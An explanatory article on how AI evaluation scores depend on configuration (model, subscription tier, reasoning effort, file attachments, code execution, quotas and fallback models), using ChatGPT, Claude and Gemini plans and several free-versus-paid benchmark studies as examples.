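# How Subscription Tiers, File Attachments and Code Execution Change AI Evaluation Results

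## What is being tested: a model, a product or a configuration

To evaluate an AI system, testers give it a set of tasks and score its output. Companies, governments and researchers use the scores to compare systems, choose what to buy and judge what harm people could do with a system. The scores often appear under a brand name such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, but each brand covers several models and many ways of running them. The same questions can produce different results depending on the tester's subscription plan, whether the system receives the actual files a task depends on, and whether it can run code.

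Suppose two testers have the same spreadsheet of 4,000 customer orders, listing the date, region and amount of each. Both ask ChatGPT which region had the highest average order in the third quarter. One has a free account and describes the spreadsheet instead of attaching it, giving the column names, the number of rows and the rough range of the amounts. ChatGPT explains how to calculate the averages (keep the third-quarter rows, group them by region, take the mean) but gives no figure. The other tester pays for the Plus plan, attaches the file and has code execution available. ChatGPT writes a short program, runs it on all 4,000 rows and returns an average for each region. The testers then report opposite conclusions about whether ChatGPT can analyse a spreadsheet.

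The two observations are compatible, but the free user's conclusion goes too far. The description contained no individual order amounts, so no model could have calculated the averages from it. Explaining the method or asking for the data was about the best possible answer.

The free user could have attached the spreadsheet too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, as of 2 December 2026, lists file uploads and data analysis among the free features, within separate limits, and OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* gave free users three uploads a day in late November. The two testers also used different models, so the example does not show that the difference between the free and paid plans caused the gap in their results.

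### The parts of a tested system

A model is a trained network that takes in text (and often images) and produces text. GPT-5.6 Luna, which answered the free user, is a model. A product, such as ChatGPT, is an app or service built around one or more models, with its own instructions, file handling and tools. An access tier is a free or paid plan that determines which models, settings, tools and quotas a user gets. ChatGPT's tiers include Free and Plus. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, as of 27 November 2026, when a user reaches a limit on the higher thinking levels, the chat may continue with another available model. Because of this switch, called a fallback, a long test on one account can start on one model and finish on another.

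A tester can also bypass the product and use the API, the programming interface through which developers send requests to a model and set its options. A sample request in OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* guide has separate fields for the model (gpt-6-astra), a tool for running code with four gigabytes of memory, standing instructions and the question. The instructions tell the model to act as a maths tutor and to answer by writing and running code, and the question is to solve 3x + 11 = 14. Any setting the developer leaves out takes a default value, which for memory is one gigabyte. A ChatGPT user depends on the same kinds of choices, but OpenAI makes many of them without showing the user, partly based on the user's plan.

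Models read and write text in units called tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word. A row such as "2026-08-14,North,182.50" has 24 characters including its line break, or about six tokens by that rule, so the 4,000 orders would come to about 24,000 tokens if pasted as text. The true figure is probably higher, because digits and punctuation tend to break into smaller pieces than ordinary words.

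Whether the pasted rows fit depends on the model's context window, the amount of text, counted in tokens, that it can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to a working memory and includes the model's own response in the count. The pasted orders would fit in a window of 200,000 tokens but not in one of 16,000.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. ChatGPT offers it as a choice of levels such as Medium and High. OpenAI bills the tokens used for this reasoning as output tokens, although they don't appear in the answer.

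Code execution is a tool that runs programs the model writes and returns their output. Companies also sell it as "code interpreter" or "data analysis". According to OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT writes and runs Python for *some* data-analysis tasks, so a tester who attaches a file cannot assume that any code ran.

The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. ChatGPT's sandbox has no access to the web, so a program that tried to fetch today's exchange rate and convert the orders into euros would fail there, though it would work on an ordinary laptop.

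A harness is the software that presents test tasks to a model, gives it tools and collects its answers. A simple one might be a script that sends 200 spreadsheet questions through the API, passes each program the model writes to a sandbox and saves the replies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an evaluation harness, which runs the tests and grades the results, from an agent harness, or scaffold, which lets the model act through tools over many steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is an agent harness, so testing it means testing the software and a model together. According to Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) in *Harness-Bench*, an agent harness organises the prompts and context, exposes the tools, manages the state of the work and handles errors. If a program crashes halfway, for example, one harness may prompt the model to try again while another may end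 the attempt.

A configuration is everything besides the test question that can affect the answer, including the model, the effort setting, the tools, the treatment of files, the instructions, the limits and the date. Researchers increasingly count configurations separately from models. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) covers 19 models in 25 configurations, because six models ran at both a light and a high effort setting. *SQBench* (2026), a test of workplace tasks, also treats each effort setting of a model as a separate configuration. The terminology is not settled, and *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) uses "system" for the combination of model, harness and effort, on the grounds that a model cannot be separated from the software that runs it.

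### A score as a function

For a given set of questions and a given way of grading the answers, the dependence looks like this:

score = *f*(model, effort, inputs, tools, instructions, limits)

The two testers with the spreadsheet used configurations that differed in almost every respect. The plan details below are from late November and early December 2026, and the Plus user selected GPT-6 at the High level.

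| Term | Free user | Plus user |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |
| Effort | The plan's default | High |
| Inputs | A description of the table | The spreadsheet file |
| Tools | No code run | Python in a sandbox |
| Instructions | The question alone | The question alone |
| Limits | 3 uploads a day | Up to 80 uploads every 3 hours |

The first four terms alone, with only the two values the table lists for each, allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 configurations, and the testers tried two of them.

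The terms also affect one another, so *f* is not a sum in which each feature adds a fixed number of points. Code execution doesn't help with the free user's question, because there are no rows for a program to run on. With the file attached, it may determine whether the answer is right. Its effect on the score therefore can't be stated without specifying the other terms. Effort and output limits also interact. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a cap on output length can stop an otherwise valid response before it reaches its answer. Since reasoning tokens count as output, raising the effort under a tight cap can turn a correct answer into a blank one. A grader would mark the blank as a failure, and a reader of the score might mistake it for a lack of ability.

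The formula omits product, tier and harness because they affect results through the terms it already includes. A tier limits the choice of model and effort and sets the quotas. A product supplies its own instructions and its own way of handling attachments. In a test through the API, the harness performs most of these functions.

A brand name specifies almost none of the terms. "ChatGPT" identifies the company and the app, but even the option a user selects in the app may not identify the model. In late November 2026, OpenAI was moving users to a new model menu. Users who had selected "Latest" got GPT-6.2 with the new menu and GPT-6 with the old one, so two Plus subscribers with the same selection could have tested different models on the same day. An API model name is more exact, and a snapshot (a dated, fixed version that testers can request by name) is more exact still, but both specify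 only the first of the six terms.

A paper can describe the rest of the configuration briefly. *Razavi-Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning about analog circuits, does so in a few lines. Each model receives one message containing the question and, where needed, the circuit diagram. It has no system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's question), tools or web access. It runs at its highest effort setting and maximum output length, and answers every question three times.

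Evaluators repeat trials because the same configuration can produce different answers on different runs. Some of this variation is deliberate, since models normally choose among likely next tokens with some randomness. Evaluators can remove this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, but some variation remains, for instance from the way a provider batches requests. A reported score is therefore an estimate of a configuration's average score over many runs.

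*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which concerns a benchmark for general AI assistants, calls scores from a single scaffold "scaffold-conditional point estimates, not model properties". *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the milder claim that a score on a leaderboard depends as much on how the evaluators measured it as on which model they tested. The milder claim seems better, because the model still affects the score, and a much stronger model can be expected to do better under most settings. The problem is attributing a small gap between two scores to the models when other parts of the setup also differed.

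### Three questions an evaluation may ask

No configuration is correct for every purpose. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide that the US standards agency NIST released in January 2026, begins with the evaluator's objectives. So does *Best Practice* (2026), the joint guidance of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Three objectives recur, and each corresponds to a different operation on the function above.

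An evaluator may want to know the best a model can do. A government agency worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks would, because an attacker will not stop at the default settings. The evaluator is then looking for the maximum of *f* for that model over all the other terms. To approach it, evaluators raise the effort, supply the files and tools and try different instructions, a process known as elicitation. Similarly, when Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, it uses a model's highest score on a benchmark if there are several from different effort settings or providers.

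The maximum is hard to measure. Nobody can try every configuration, so a better prompt or tool might beat the best result so far. That result may also be too high, because the highest of twenty noisy scores is partly luck. For this reason, the International Network's guidance tells evaluators to tune their settings on one set of questions and report results on another.

A school that wants to know whether pupils can rely on a free chatbot needs to measure instead what a typical user gets. That is the average of *f* over the configurations people actually use, weighted by how often they use them. Testing with maximum effort or a carefully tuned prompt might raise the score, but it would be a mistake because few pupils would have either. The weights are hard to choose because ordinary users include both an accountant who attaches a spreadsheet to every question and a pupil who never attaches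 anything. The free user in the opening example represents only those who describe their data without sharing it, so an evaluator has to say which users the test represents.

The purpose of a comparison between two systems determines whether to hold everything except the model constant. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* recommends a standardised scaffold for comparing models and leading products such as Claude Code for assessing the frontier of capability. A buyer choosing between two products would also want to test each with its own software, because that is how staff will use it.

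What counts as "the same conditions" is open to some interpretation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to always grade all outputs by the same criteria, but lets the conditions for producing them depend on the evaluation's goal, since a prompt that suits one model can lower another's performance.

The choice of what to test can reverse a ranking. In a hypothetical test on spreadsheet questions, model A scores 70 and model B scores 75 without code execution, but A scores 85 and B scores 80 with it. Both rankings are correct for the configuration tested. A company whose staff will have code execution switched on should choose A, but it would choose B if it saw only the scores from the test without tools.

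## What a subscription tier changes

A subscription plan affects test scores because it determines which model answers, which effort levels are available, how large the context window is, how many files a user can send and what happens when the user reaches a limit. Companies bundle these differently, so moving from a free plan to a paid one can replace nearly the whole tested system or only raise the quotas.

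### ChatGPT

OpenAI's model names combine a version number with a word that indicates the model's balance of capability and cost. Astra is the most capable and Luna is the cheapest. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, describes Sol and Luna as faster, more affordable models trained with similar methods. The table shows the plans as OpenAI documented them on 3 and 4 December 2026.

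| Plan | Model in ordinary chats | Thinking levels | File uploads | Files per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | GPT-5.6 Luna | Default, Think | 3 a day | 5 |
| Go | GPT-5.6 Luna | Default, Think | 80 every 3 hours | 25 |
| Plus | GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6.2 | Instant, Medium, High | 80 every 3 hours | 25 |
| Pro | As Plus, and GPT-6 Pro | As Plus, and Extra High and Pro | 80 every 3 hours | 40 |
| Business, Enterprise | As Pro | As Pro | 80 every 3 hours | 40 |

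A paid tier can use the same model as the free one. As of October 2026, OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?* lists more file uploads, more data analysis with Python and a larger context window for the paid Go tier than for Free. Both tiers use GPT-5.6 Luna, even when the user presses Think, a button that gives the model more time to work through a question. A difference between Free and Go on a short text question is therefore probably noise, but on a long document it could come from the context window.

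The step from Go to Plus changes both the model and the effort levels, and a tester can't separate the two changes within the app. In an ordinary chat, Plus subscribers cannot select Luna and free users cannot select Sol, so the two plans have no model in common. A higher score on Plus could therefore come from the model, the effort level or the larger allowances.

The step from Plus to Pro can change the model as well as the effort level. When the user has selected GPT-6, Instant through Extra High run on GPT-6 Sol, while Pro, the level above Extra High, runs on GPT-6 Astra. Since mid-October 2026, the Pro level can also split a task among several agents working in parallel, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. A tester who gets a better answer after moving from High to Pro therefore can't attribute the improvement to longer thinking alone.

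Plus subscribers can use Astra in Work, the part of ChatGPT for longer tasks with documents and connected apps, and in Codex, the coding tool, but not in ordinary chats. Even when a model has the same name in chats as in Work and Codex, it may not be the same model. In August 2026, OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chats and left the version in Work and Codex unchanged, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). "ChatGPT Plus" therefore doesn't identify the tested system unless the tester also says which part of the app they used.

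OpenAI's documents conflict on which model the free plan uses. The release notes for 7 October 2026 assigned GPT-6 Luna to Free and Go users, with the rollout to begin the next day, and *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (Moon, 2026) reported the same expansion. The December help page gives GPT-5.6 Luna for both plans, in several places. The table follows the help page because it is newer and because the October page on Go agrees with it. However, some of the help page's wording looks old, because it describes GPT-5.6 Luna as "becoming" the default, a change OpenAI had announced for August. Someone testing a free account in December could report the plan, the date and the documented model, but should not present the version number as something they observed.

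A newer model can also lack a feature that an older one has. Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*, reported on 24 November that a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for chat was rolling out. According to OpenAI's upload page as of early December, GPT-6 at Instant can transcribe recordings of up to six minutes on eligible paid plans, but GPT-6.2 in Chat cannot transcribe uploaded recordings at all, though they may still attach normally. A Plus subscriber who selects "Latest" and gets GPT-6.2 could therefore conclude that ChatGPT can't transcribe audio, even though another subscriber who selects GPT-6 gets a transcript.

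A tier's context window is harder to establish than its model. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed a 27,000-token window for free users of GPT-5.5 Instant, the fast model at the time, with room for about 12 pages of the user's own input. The rest of the window holds OpenAI's instructions, tool descriptions, any stored memories, the model's reasoning and the answer. Google equates a million tokens with 1,500 pages, or about 670 tokens a page. At that rate, 12 pages is roughly 8,000 tokens, less than a third of the advertised window. The 4,000 orders from the opening example, at 24,000 tokens or more, would nominally fit in the window but need about three times the space available for input.

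### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic includes code execution in every Claude plan but reserves its strongest models for paying users. As of May 2026, Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* listed code execution for Free, Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise users, with a limit of 30 MB per file. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, from November 2026, free users can't use the Fable models, and Pro subscribers must buy usage credits to use them. Max and Ultra subscribers can spend up to half of their weekly limit on Fable models at no extra cost.

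"Claude Pro" is thus a poor description of a tested system. One Pro subscriber may have bought credits and tested Fable 5.2, while another stayed within the plan and tested a weaker model. Until 19 July 2026, a promotion also let Pro subscribers use Fable 5 within their normal weekly limit. A subscriber who tested Fable 5 that way in July would have needed credits to repeat the test in August. Anthropic also offered extra Fable usage for a limited time after it launched Fable 5.2, so a test during that period may overstate what a subscriber usually gets.

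Claude's sandbox can be more capable on the free plan than on a company's plan. By default, Anthropic lets Claude download software packages on Free, Pro and Max, but turns off network access for new Enterprise customers. If a task needs a Python package that the sandbox lacks, Claude can install it on a free account but not on a new Enterprise account that kept the default. Anthropic's page lists two different defaults for Team plans, with network access off in one place and on for package managers only in another, so a tester on a Team account would have to check the organisation's settings.

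Google's plans differ mainly in which models they offer and how much use they allow. The plans, prices and models below come from Google's *Get more out of Gemini*, as of early December 2026. The context window sizes come from Google's help page as it stood in May.

| Plan | Price per month | Models in the Gemini app | Usage limit compared with Free | Context window (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
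| Free | $0 | Chosen automatically | 1× | 32,000 tokens |
| AI Plus | $4.99 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 2× | 128,000 tokens |
| AI Pro | $19.99 | Hydrogen, Neon | 4× | 1 million tokens |
| AI Ultra | $99.99 or $199.99 | Hydrogen, Neon, Carbon | 20× or 80× | 1 million tokens |

At 670 tokens a page, a 100-page report is about 67,000 tokens, which would overflow the free window but fit in all the others. Google warns that when content exceeds the window, Gemini may not consider all of it, so the user may get a fluent answer based on only part of the report.

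It is unclear whether these windows still apply. Google's page for work and school accounts still listed 32,000 and 1 million tokens in August 2026, but both pages predate Gemini 4, and the December plan page doesn't list a window for each plan. A tester could measure the window by placing a fact at the start of increasingly long documents and noting the length at which Gemini stops finding it.

Google began rolling out Carbon, the strongest Gemini 4 model, to AI Ultra subscribers on 10 November 2026, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026). By December, AI Pro subscribers could also use it in Google Search, but not in the Gemini app. So an AI Pro subscriber can get different models depending on where they type the question.

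Google's free plan has changed even faster. According to its *Release Notes*, Google made Gemini 3 Flash the app's default in December 2025, then announced 3.5 Flash for everyone in May 2026 and 3.6 Flash in July. Also in July, Google's subscription page listed access to a "Flash-Lite" model under the free plan. By December it listed "Auto model selection" instead. An undated result for "free Gemini" could refer to any of these.

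### How code execution reached free users

The differences between free and paid ChatGPT have changed since the older comparisons. In March 2023 OpenAI announced code interpreter, an experimental ChatGPT plugin that could run Python and handle uploaded files, and in July it opened the tool to all Plus subscribers. Free users at that time had GPT-3.5 and couldn't upload files or run code, while Plus subscribers had GPT-4 and could do both. A 2023 study that found paid ChatGPT better at data analysis therefore compared systems that differed in model, file access and tools, so its result can't show how much each contributed.

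OpenAI removed most of that contrast in May 2024, when it released GPT-4o and gave free users file uploads, data analysis and the same model as Plus subscribers. The main difference was that Plus subscribers could send up to five times as many messages. When free users ran out of GPT-4o messages, ChatGPT switched them to GPT-3.5, so a free account could be nearly the same system as a paid one for the first few questions of the day and a model generation behind it later.

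Anthropic later widened access in a similar way. It introduced file creation with code execution in September 2025 for Max, Team and Enterprise customers, and by May 2026 every plan included it.

In 2023, users had to pay to run code. At the end of 2026, paying for ChatGPT or Claude usually gets them a stronger model, more reasoning effort and higher quotas. OpenAI gives free users unlimited everyday text chats but limits how much data analysis they can do. A claim such as "the free version can't analyse data" was right in 2023 and is now generally wrong, though it may still be true for a free user who has used up the allowance.

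### Quotas and the length of a test

Suppose a tester has 30 tasks, each with one spreadsheet, and wants to run them on a free ChatGPT account. At three uploads a day, this takes ten days. Running every task three times to average out random variation takes thirty days. A Plus subscriber can make 80 of those 90 uploads in the first three hours and the other ten soon afterwards.

The free plan forces testers to go slowly, which makes the product more likely to change during a test. A thirty-day test that began on 1 October 2026 would have included the date on which OpenAI said GPT-6 would start reaching free users. If GPT-6 did reach the account then, about a quarter of the answers would have come from the old model and the rest from the new one. The Plus subscriber's answers, all collected in one afternoon, would have come from a single release.

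OpenAI may lower upload limits at peak hours, and failed uploads sometimes count towards them. ChatGPT does not show how much of the quota remains, so a tester can't plan the day's work exactly.

Working around the upload quota tends to change the test. A free user could paste the data as text, since text chats are unlimited, but then the model has no file, and a long table may not fit in the context window. The user could also pack ten spreadsheets into one ZIP archive, which ChatGPT may be able to open, but only when data analysis is available. The model then has to find the right spreadsheet, so a failure might come from the archive rather than the analysis. Describing the file uses no uploads but leaves out the data, as in the opening example.

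Gemini's usage limits have become harder to plan a test around. 9to5Google's *Google details Gemini’s daily prompt and image gen/edit usage limits* reported that in September 2025 free users had five prompts a day on Gemini 2.5 Pro and AI Pro subscribers had 100, so a 30-question test on a free account would have taken six days. On 20 May 2026 Google switched to limits based on computing power, which take into account the complexity of the prompt, the features in use and the length of the chat (9to5Google, 2026). The allowance refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit. Google publishes how the plans compare (AI Pro gets four times the free allowance), but a tester can't work out from this how many questions either plan will answer. Tasks with large files will probably use up the allowance sooner than short questions, so a mixed test may stop partway through its hardest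 part.

Subscribers to the same plan can have different allowances. In late September 2026, OpenAI reopened its $200 Pro plan to new subscribers with a lower allowance. Existing subscribers would keep the old one until 29 October, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. On that day, OpenAI cancelled the reduction and doubled the lower allowance for Work and Codex to match the higher one. For about a month, one Pro subscriber could have had twice the allowance of another at the same price.

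OpenAI's terms for Pro accounts prohibit automatic extraction of data, and OpenAI may restrict an account for misuse. People who test the consumer app therefore often enter questions by hand rather than with a script, which limits how many they can run.

### When the model changes during a test

Some chat apps choose a model for each question. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router that sent easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. Google's free plan now has automatic model selection. ChatGPT Business has a related setting called "Higher intelligence" that controls whether ChatGPT automatically adds thinking when the user has selected Instant. If it does, the effort can vary between questions even though the selected level stays the same.

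A test of what free users typically get should include automatic model selection, because it is part of the product. The score is then an average over the mix of models that the questions triggered. A test with more hard questions might get the stronger model more often, so results from a short quiz may not carry over to a demanding one.

Reaching a usage limit can change which model answers, regardless of the question. On ChatGPT's $200 Pro plan, a user who reaches the weekly limit on GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium, an older model at a lower effort level. On the $100 plan, GPT-6 Pro and the older GPT-5.6 Sol Pro share a weekly allowance, so a tester who uses one for practice questions has less left of both.

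The effect on a score is easy to calculate if the questions come in random order. When one model answers a share *p* of them and a fallback answers the rest, the expected score is

*S* = *p* × *s*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *s*₂

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the scores each model would get on the whole set. Take a hypothetical test of 100 questions on which GPT-6 Pro would score 80 and the fallback 60. If the switch comes after question 60, the result is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 60 = 72. Neither model would be expected to score 72 on its own. If a competing product scored 75, the tester would rank it above GPT-6 Pro, although GPT-6 Pro would have beaten it by five points with a large enough allowance.

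The switch can distort the results more when the questions are not in random order. Many tests run from easy to hard, so the fallback model would answer the hardest questions, and the drop in accuracy would look like the normal effect of difficulty. A tester who runs all the text questions before the file questions might conclude that attachments lower performance, when the model had changed in between.

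How much of this a tester can see depends on the product:

- ChatGPT displays the time at which an allowance resets, when that information is available. For the ordinary thinking levels, OpenAI's help page doesn't name the fallback model and describes no label that would mark which answers came from it.
- Claude leaves more of the decision to the user. On Max and Ultra, someone who has used up the Fable allowance can pay for credits to continue or switch to another model. The usage settings show consumption of both the Fable allowance and the overall weekly limit, so a tester can check them before starting.
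- Gemini, according to Google's help page in May 2026, notifies users when they approach a limit and again when they reach it. They could then continue in the same chat with Fast, the quickest option. That page predates the limits based on computing power.

On a company account, the model may also change without the tester knowing. Anthropic keeps Fable 5.2 off for Enterprise customers until an administrator enables it. But unless an administrator opts out beforehand, everyone whose role already includes an older Fable model also gets 5.2 a week after launch, and it replaces the older model wherever that was the default. An employee who started a two-week test on the default model could finish it on a new one without changing any settings.

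A tester can note the selected model and the time beside every answer, and stop when a limit notice appears. Without these notes, a saved transcript may not show that the model changed. The method catches switches that the app announces, but it can't identify the model behind an automatic selection. Asking the chatbot which model it is isn't reliable, because models often give the wrong version.

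## Free and paid versions given the same test

Giving the free and paid versions of a chatbot the same questions can show what a paid plan adds. The comparisons of this kind date from March 2026 or earlier, when ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ran older models than those in the tables above. They give some idea of what changes when people pay, and of how hard it is to explain why, but their scores don't describe the plans on sale in December 2026.

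### Length, tone and willingness to answer

*AI conversation audit* (Scherr, 2026) compared health advice from three OpenAI models that represented different levels of access. On 5 March 2026, Scherr used the API to generate 1,320 short conversations (3 models × 11 health topics × 2 wordings × 20 repetitions). One wording was a plain question about a topic such as diabetes or fitness. The other added that the user had seen a social media influencer do something related to the topic.

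Software measured the length, readability and emotional tone of each answer, along with six types of possible bias. The readability measure, Flesch Reading Ease, depends on the length of sentences and words, and a higher score means easier text. Scherr did not check whether the advice was correct.

| Model | Access, according to Scherr | Average words | Average Flesch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Free until 13 February 2026 | 227 | 26.7 |
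| GPT-5.2-chat | Free at the time of the test | 305 | 41.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Paid | 423 | 42.8 |

Scherr concludes that higher tiers gave longer and more readable answers, but nearly all of the improvement in readability came from the change from the old free model to the new one. In March 2026, paid answers were about 39% longer than free ones but only one Flesch point easier to read. Mentioning an influencer in the question lowered the score by about 3.7 points, a larger difference than the one between the paid and free versions.

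US health bodies recommend a score of roughly 60 to 80 for patient material. Scherr writes that none of the 1,320 answers met this standard, but the highest score in the data is 70.2, so at least one did. The averages are still far below the recommended range.

The paid model also had the least positive tone and the highest bias scores, but these results are harder to interpret. The tone score comes from a list of positive and negative words, so an answer that names more symptoms and warning signs could score as less positive without being less kind. Answers on the same health topic were also so similar in tone that the 1,320 conversations provide about as much information about tone as 29 independent ones would.

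A small language model estimated how likely each answer was to show six kinds of bias: gender, age, religion, length, repetition and style. The average score for religious bias was 0.65 out of 1, which seems implausibly high for advice about topics such as fitness and diabetes. The six scores also rose and fell almost together, so the classifier was probably responding to some general feature of the text. Scherr describes the scores as associations that human readers would need to confirm. The best-supported result is that the paid model wrote more.

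Paid versions may also differ in how often they decline to answer. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested this with eight AI search tools in February 2025 for *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, and Fortune (2025) reported the results in March. Researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave every tool an excerpt from each article, for 1,600 queries in all. The tool had to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

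Perplexity Pro, at $20 a month, and Grok 3, at $40, identified more articles correctly than the free Perplexity and Grok 2. They also gave more wrong answers, mainly because they declined less often. A hypothetical pair of results for 200 queries shows how both can happen:

| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Paid | 95 | 85 | 20 |

The paid version is more accurate, at 47.5% against 40%, but its error rate is also higher, at 42.5% against 30%. Which one is better depends on how much an error matters. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *k* points, the free version scores 80 − 60*k* and the paid version 95 − 85*k*. The scores are equal at *k* = 0.6, and the free version scores higher above that. A journalist who would have to publish a correction after every wrong attribution should probably prefer the free version, while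 someone who checks each link anyway should prefer the paid one.

Grok 3's error rate was 94%, but the researchers counted an answer as fully correct only if the article, publisher and link were all right. Of its 200 citations, 154 led to error pages, and Grok 3 sometimes identified the right article but gave a made-up link. The researchers ran each query only once and expected that a repeat would give different answers. Because the test compared only two pairs of products in a single run, it is good evidence that paid versions can make more errors than free ones, but not that they usually do.

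### Accuracy on physics graphs and medical questions

The two studies in the next table compared the accuracy of free and paid versions and reached opposite conclusions. The difference is in percentage points, and a plus sign means the paid version scored higher.

| Test | Free version | Paid version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics graphs, spring 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Pro, 18.8% | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 15.6% | −3.2 |
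| Physics graphs, spring 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet, 17.9% | Claude 3 Opus, 22.8% | +4.9 |
| Physics graphs, spring 2024 | ChatGPT-4o, 58.6% | ChatGPT-4, 42.4% | −16.2 |
| Sleep medicine, September 2025 | GPT-3.5, 84.8% | GPT-4o, 93.4% | +8.6 |
| Sleep medicine, September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 88.3% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 95.9% | +7.6 |
| Sleep medicine, September 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 88.8% | Claude Opus 4, 93.9% | +5.1 |

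The physics results come from Polverini and Gregorcic (2024), *Evaluating vision-capable chatbots in interpreting kinematics graphs*. They used a 26-question test that physics teachers give to students. Each question has a graph of an object's motion and five possible answers. They uploaded a screenshot of each question to each of eight chatbots 30 times, in a new chat each time. If a chatbot didn't choose an answer, they marked the response wrong.

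Paying made no clear difference for Gemini or Claude, but all four of those versions scored close to 20%, the expected result of guessing. The test was therefore too hard to show which version of either model was better. The small gap between the Gemini versions could come from a single question, which Ultra answered correctly all 30 times and Pro never did. That question alone adds 3.8 points to Ultra's average.

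The ChatGPT result is much larger, but it compares a new model with an old one. Plus subscribers also had GPT-4o, so those who selected it could expect about the same score as free users. Only subscribers who stayed with GPT-4 would have scored lower overall, although GPT-4 did better on 8 of the 26 questions.

*Performance of large language models on sleep medicine certification examination* (Koç, Ataş and colleagues, 2026) reported that paid versions consistently outperformed free ones. Two sleep specialists wrote 197 multiple-choice questions modelled on a US certification exam. The researchers put each question to every chatbot three times, through its website and without tools.

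Two of their three pairs don't really compare free with paid versions. The researchers themselves list Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a previous paid version. GPT-3.5 is also an odd choice to represent free ChatGPT in September 2025. *Generative AI Takes a Statistics Exam* (2025) had already described GPT-4o in January as the default for free users, within a message limit, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August. The Gemini pair is the most convincing. The paid version answered 189 questions correctly, and the free version answered 174.

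The size of the ChatGPT gap also depends on the scoring. The paper's stated rule counts a question as correct only if all three answers are right, but its main results match its majority-vote figures. Under the strict rule, GPT-4o would drop to 92.4% and its lead over GPT-3.5 to 7.6 points. GPT-3.5 answered 22 questions correctly exactly once in three attempts, so if every attempt counts separately, it was right 88.5% of the time.

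Older exam studies mostly compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, the free and paid models of 2023. The review *Evaluating the Potential and Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5 and 4.0 in Medical Licensing and In-Training Examinations* lists 53 studies of those models on medical exams alone. In dentistry, Felemban and colleagues found scores of 78% for GPT-3.5, 85% for GPT-4 and 90% for GPT-4 Turbo, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in odontology education*. When they repeated the test ten months later, GPT-3.5 had improved and the paid models had stayed about the same, so the gap between plans can shrink within a year.

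A free product from one company can also match a paid product from another. DeepSeek V3, which is free, scored 91.4% on the sleep medicine questions, only 2.5 points below Claude Opus 4. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers used at no cost, scored 25% higher than GPT-4 on their own measure for medical answers. These comparisons are useful for choosing between companies, but they don't show what a Gemini user would gain by upgrading.

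### Why a plan comparison can't identify the cause

A comparison between two plans gives one number for the whole bundle of features. In the notation of the first section, with 1 for the paid plan and 0 for the free one:

gap = *f*(*m*₁, *e*₁, *c*₁, *t*₁) − *f*(*m*₀, *e*₀, *c*₀, *t*₀)

Here *m* is the model, *e* the effort, *c* the context window and *t* the tools. The comparison tests only the free and paid versions, with no combinations in between, so it can't show how much each of the four contributes to the gap.

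The division can be ambiguous even with only two ingredients, as shown by the results in *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering* (Antaki, Mikhail and colleagues, 2025). In August 2025, the study tested three sizes of GPT-5 through the API on 260 multiple-choice questions about eye medicine. The questions came from a paywalled collection, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training.

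| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 95.4% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.7% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 82.3% | 83.1% |

Suppose a free plan offered GPT-5-nano at low effort and a paid plan offered GPT-5 at high effort. The paid plan would score 19.2 points higher. Switching from nano to GPT-5 first adds 17.7 points, and then raising the effort adds 1.5. Raising the effort first adds 5.8 points, and then switching to GPT-5 adds 13.4. The effect of effort therefore depends on the model, and a tester who compared only the two plans could not measure it for either one.

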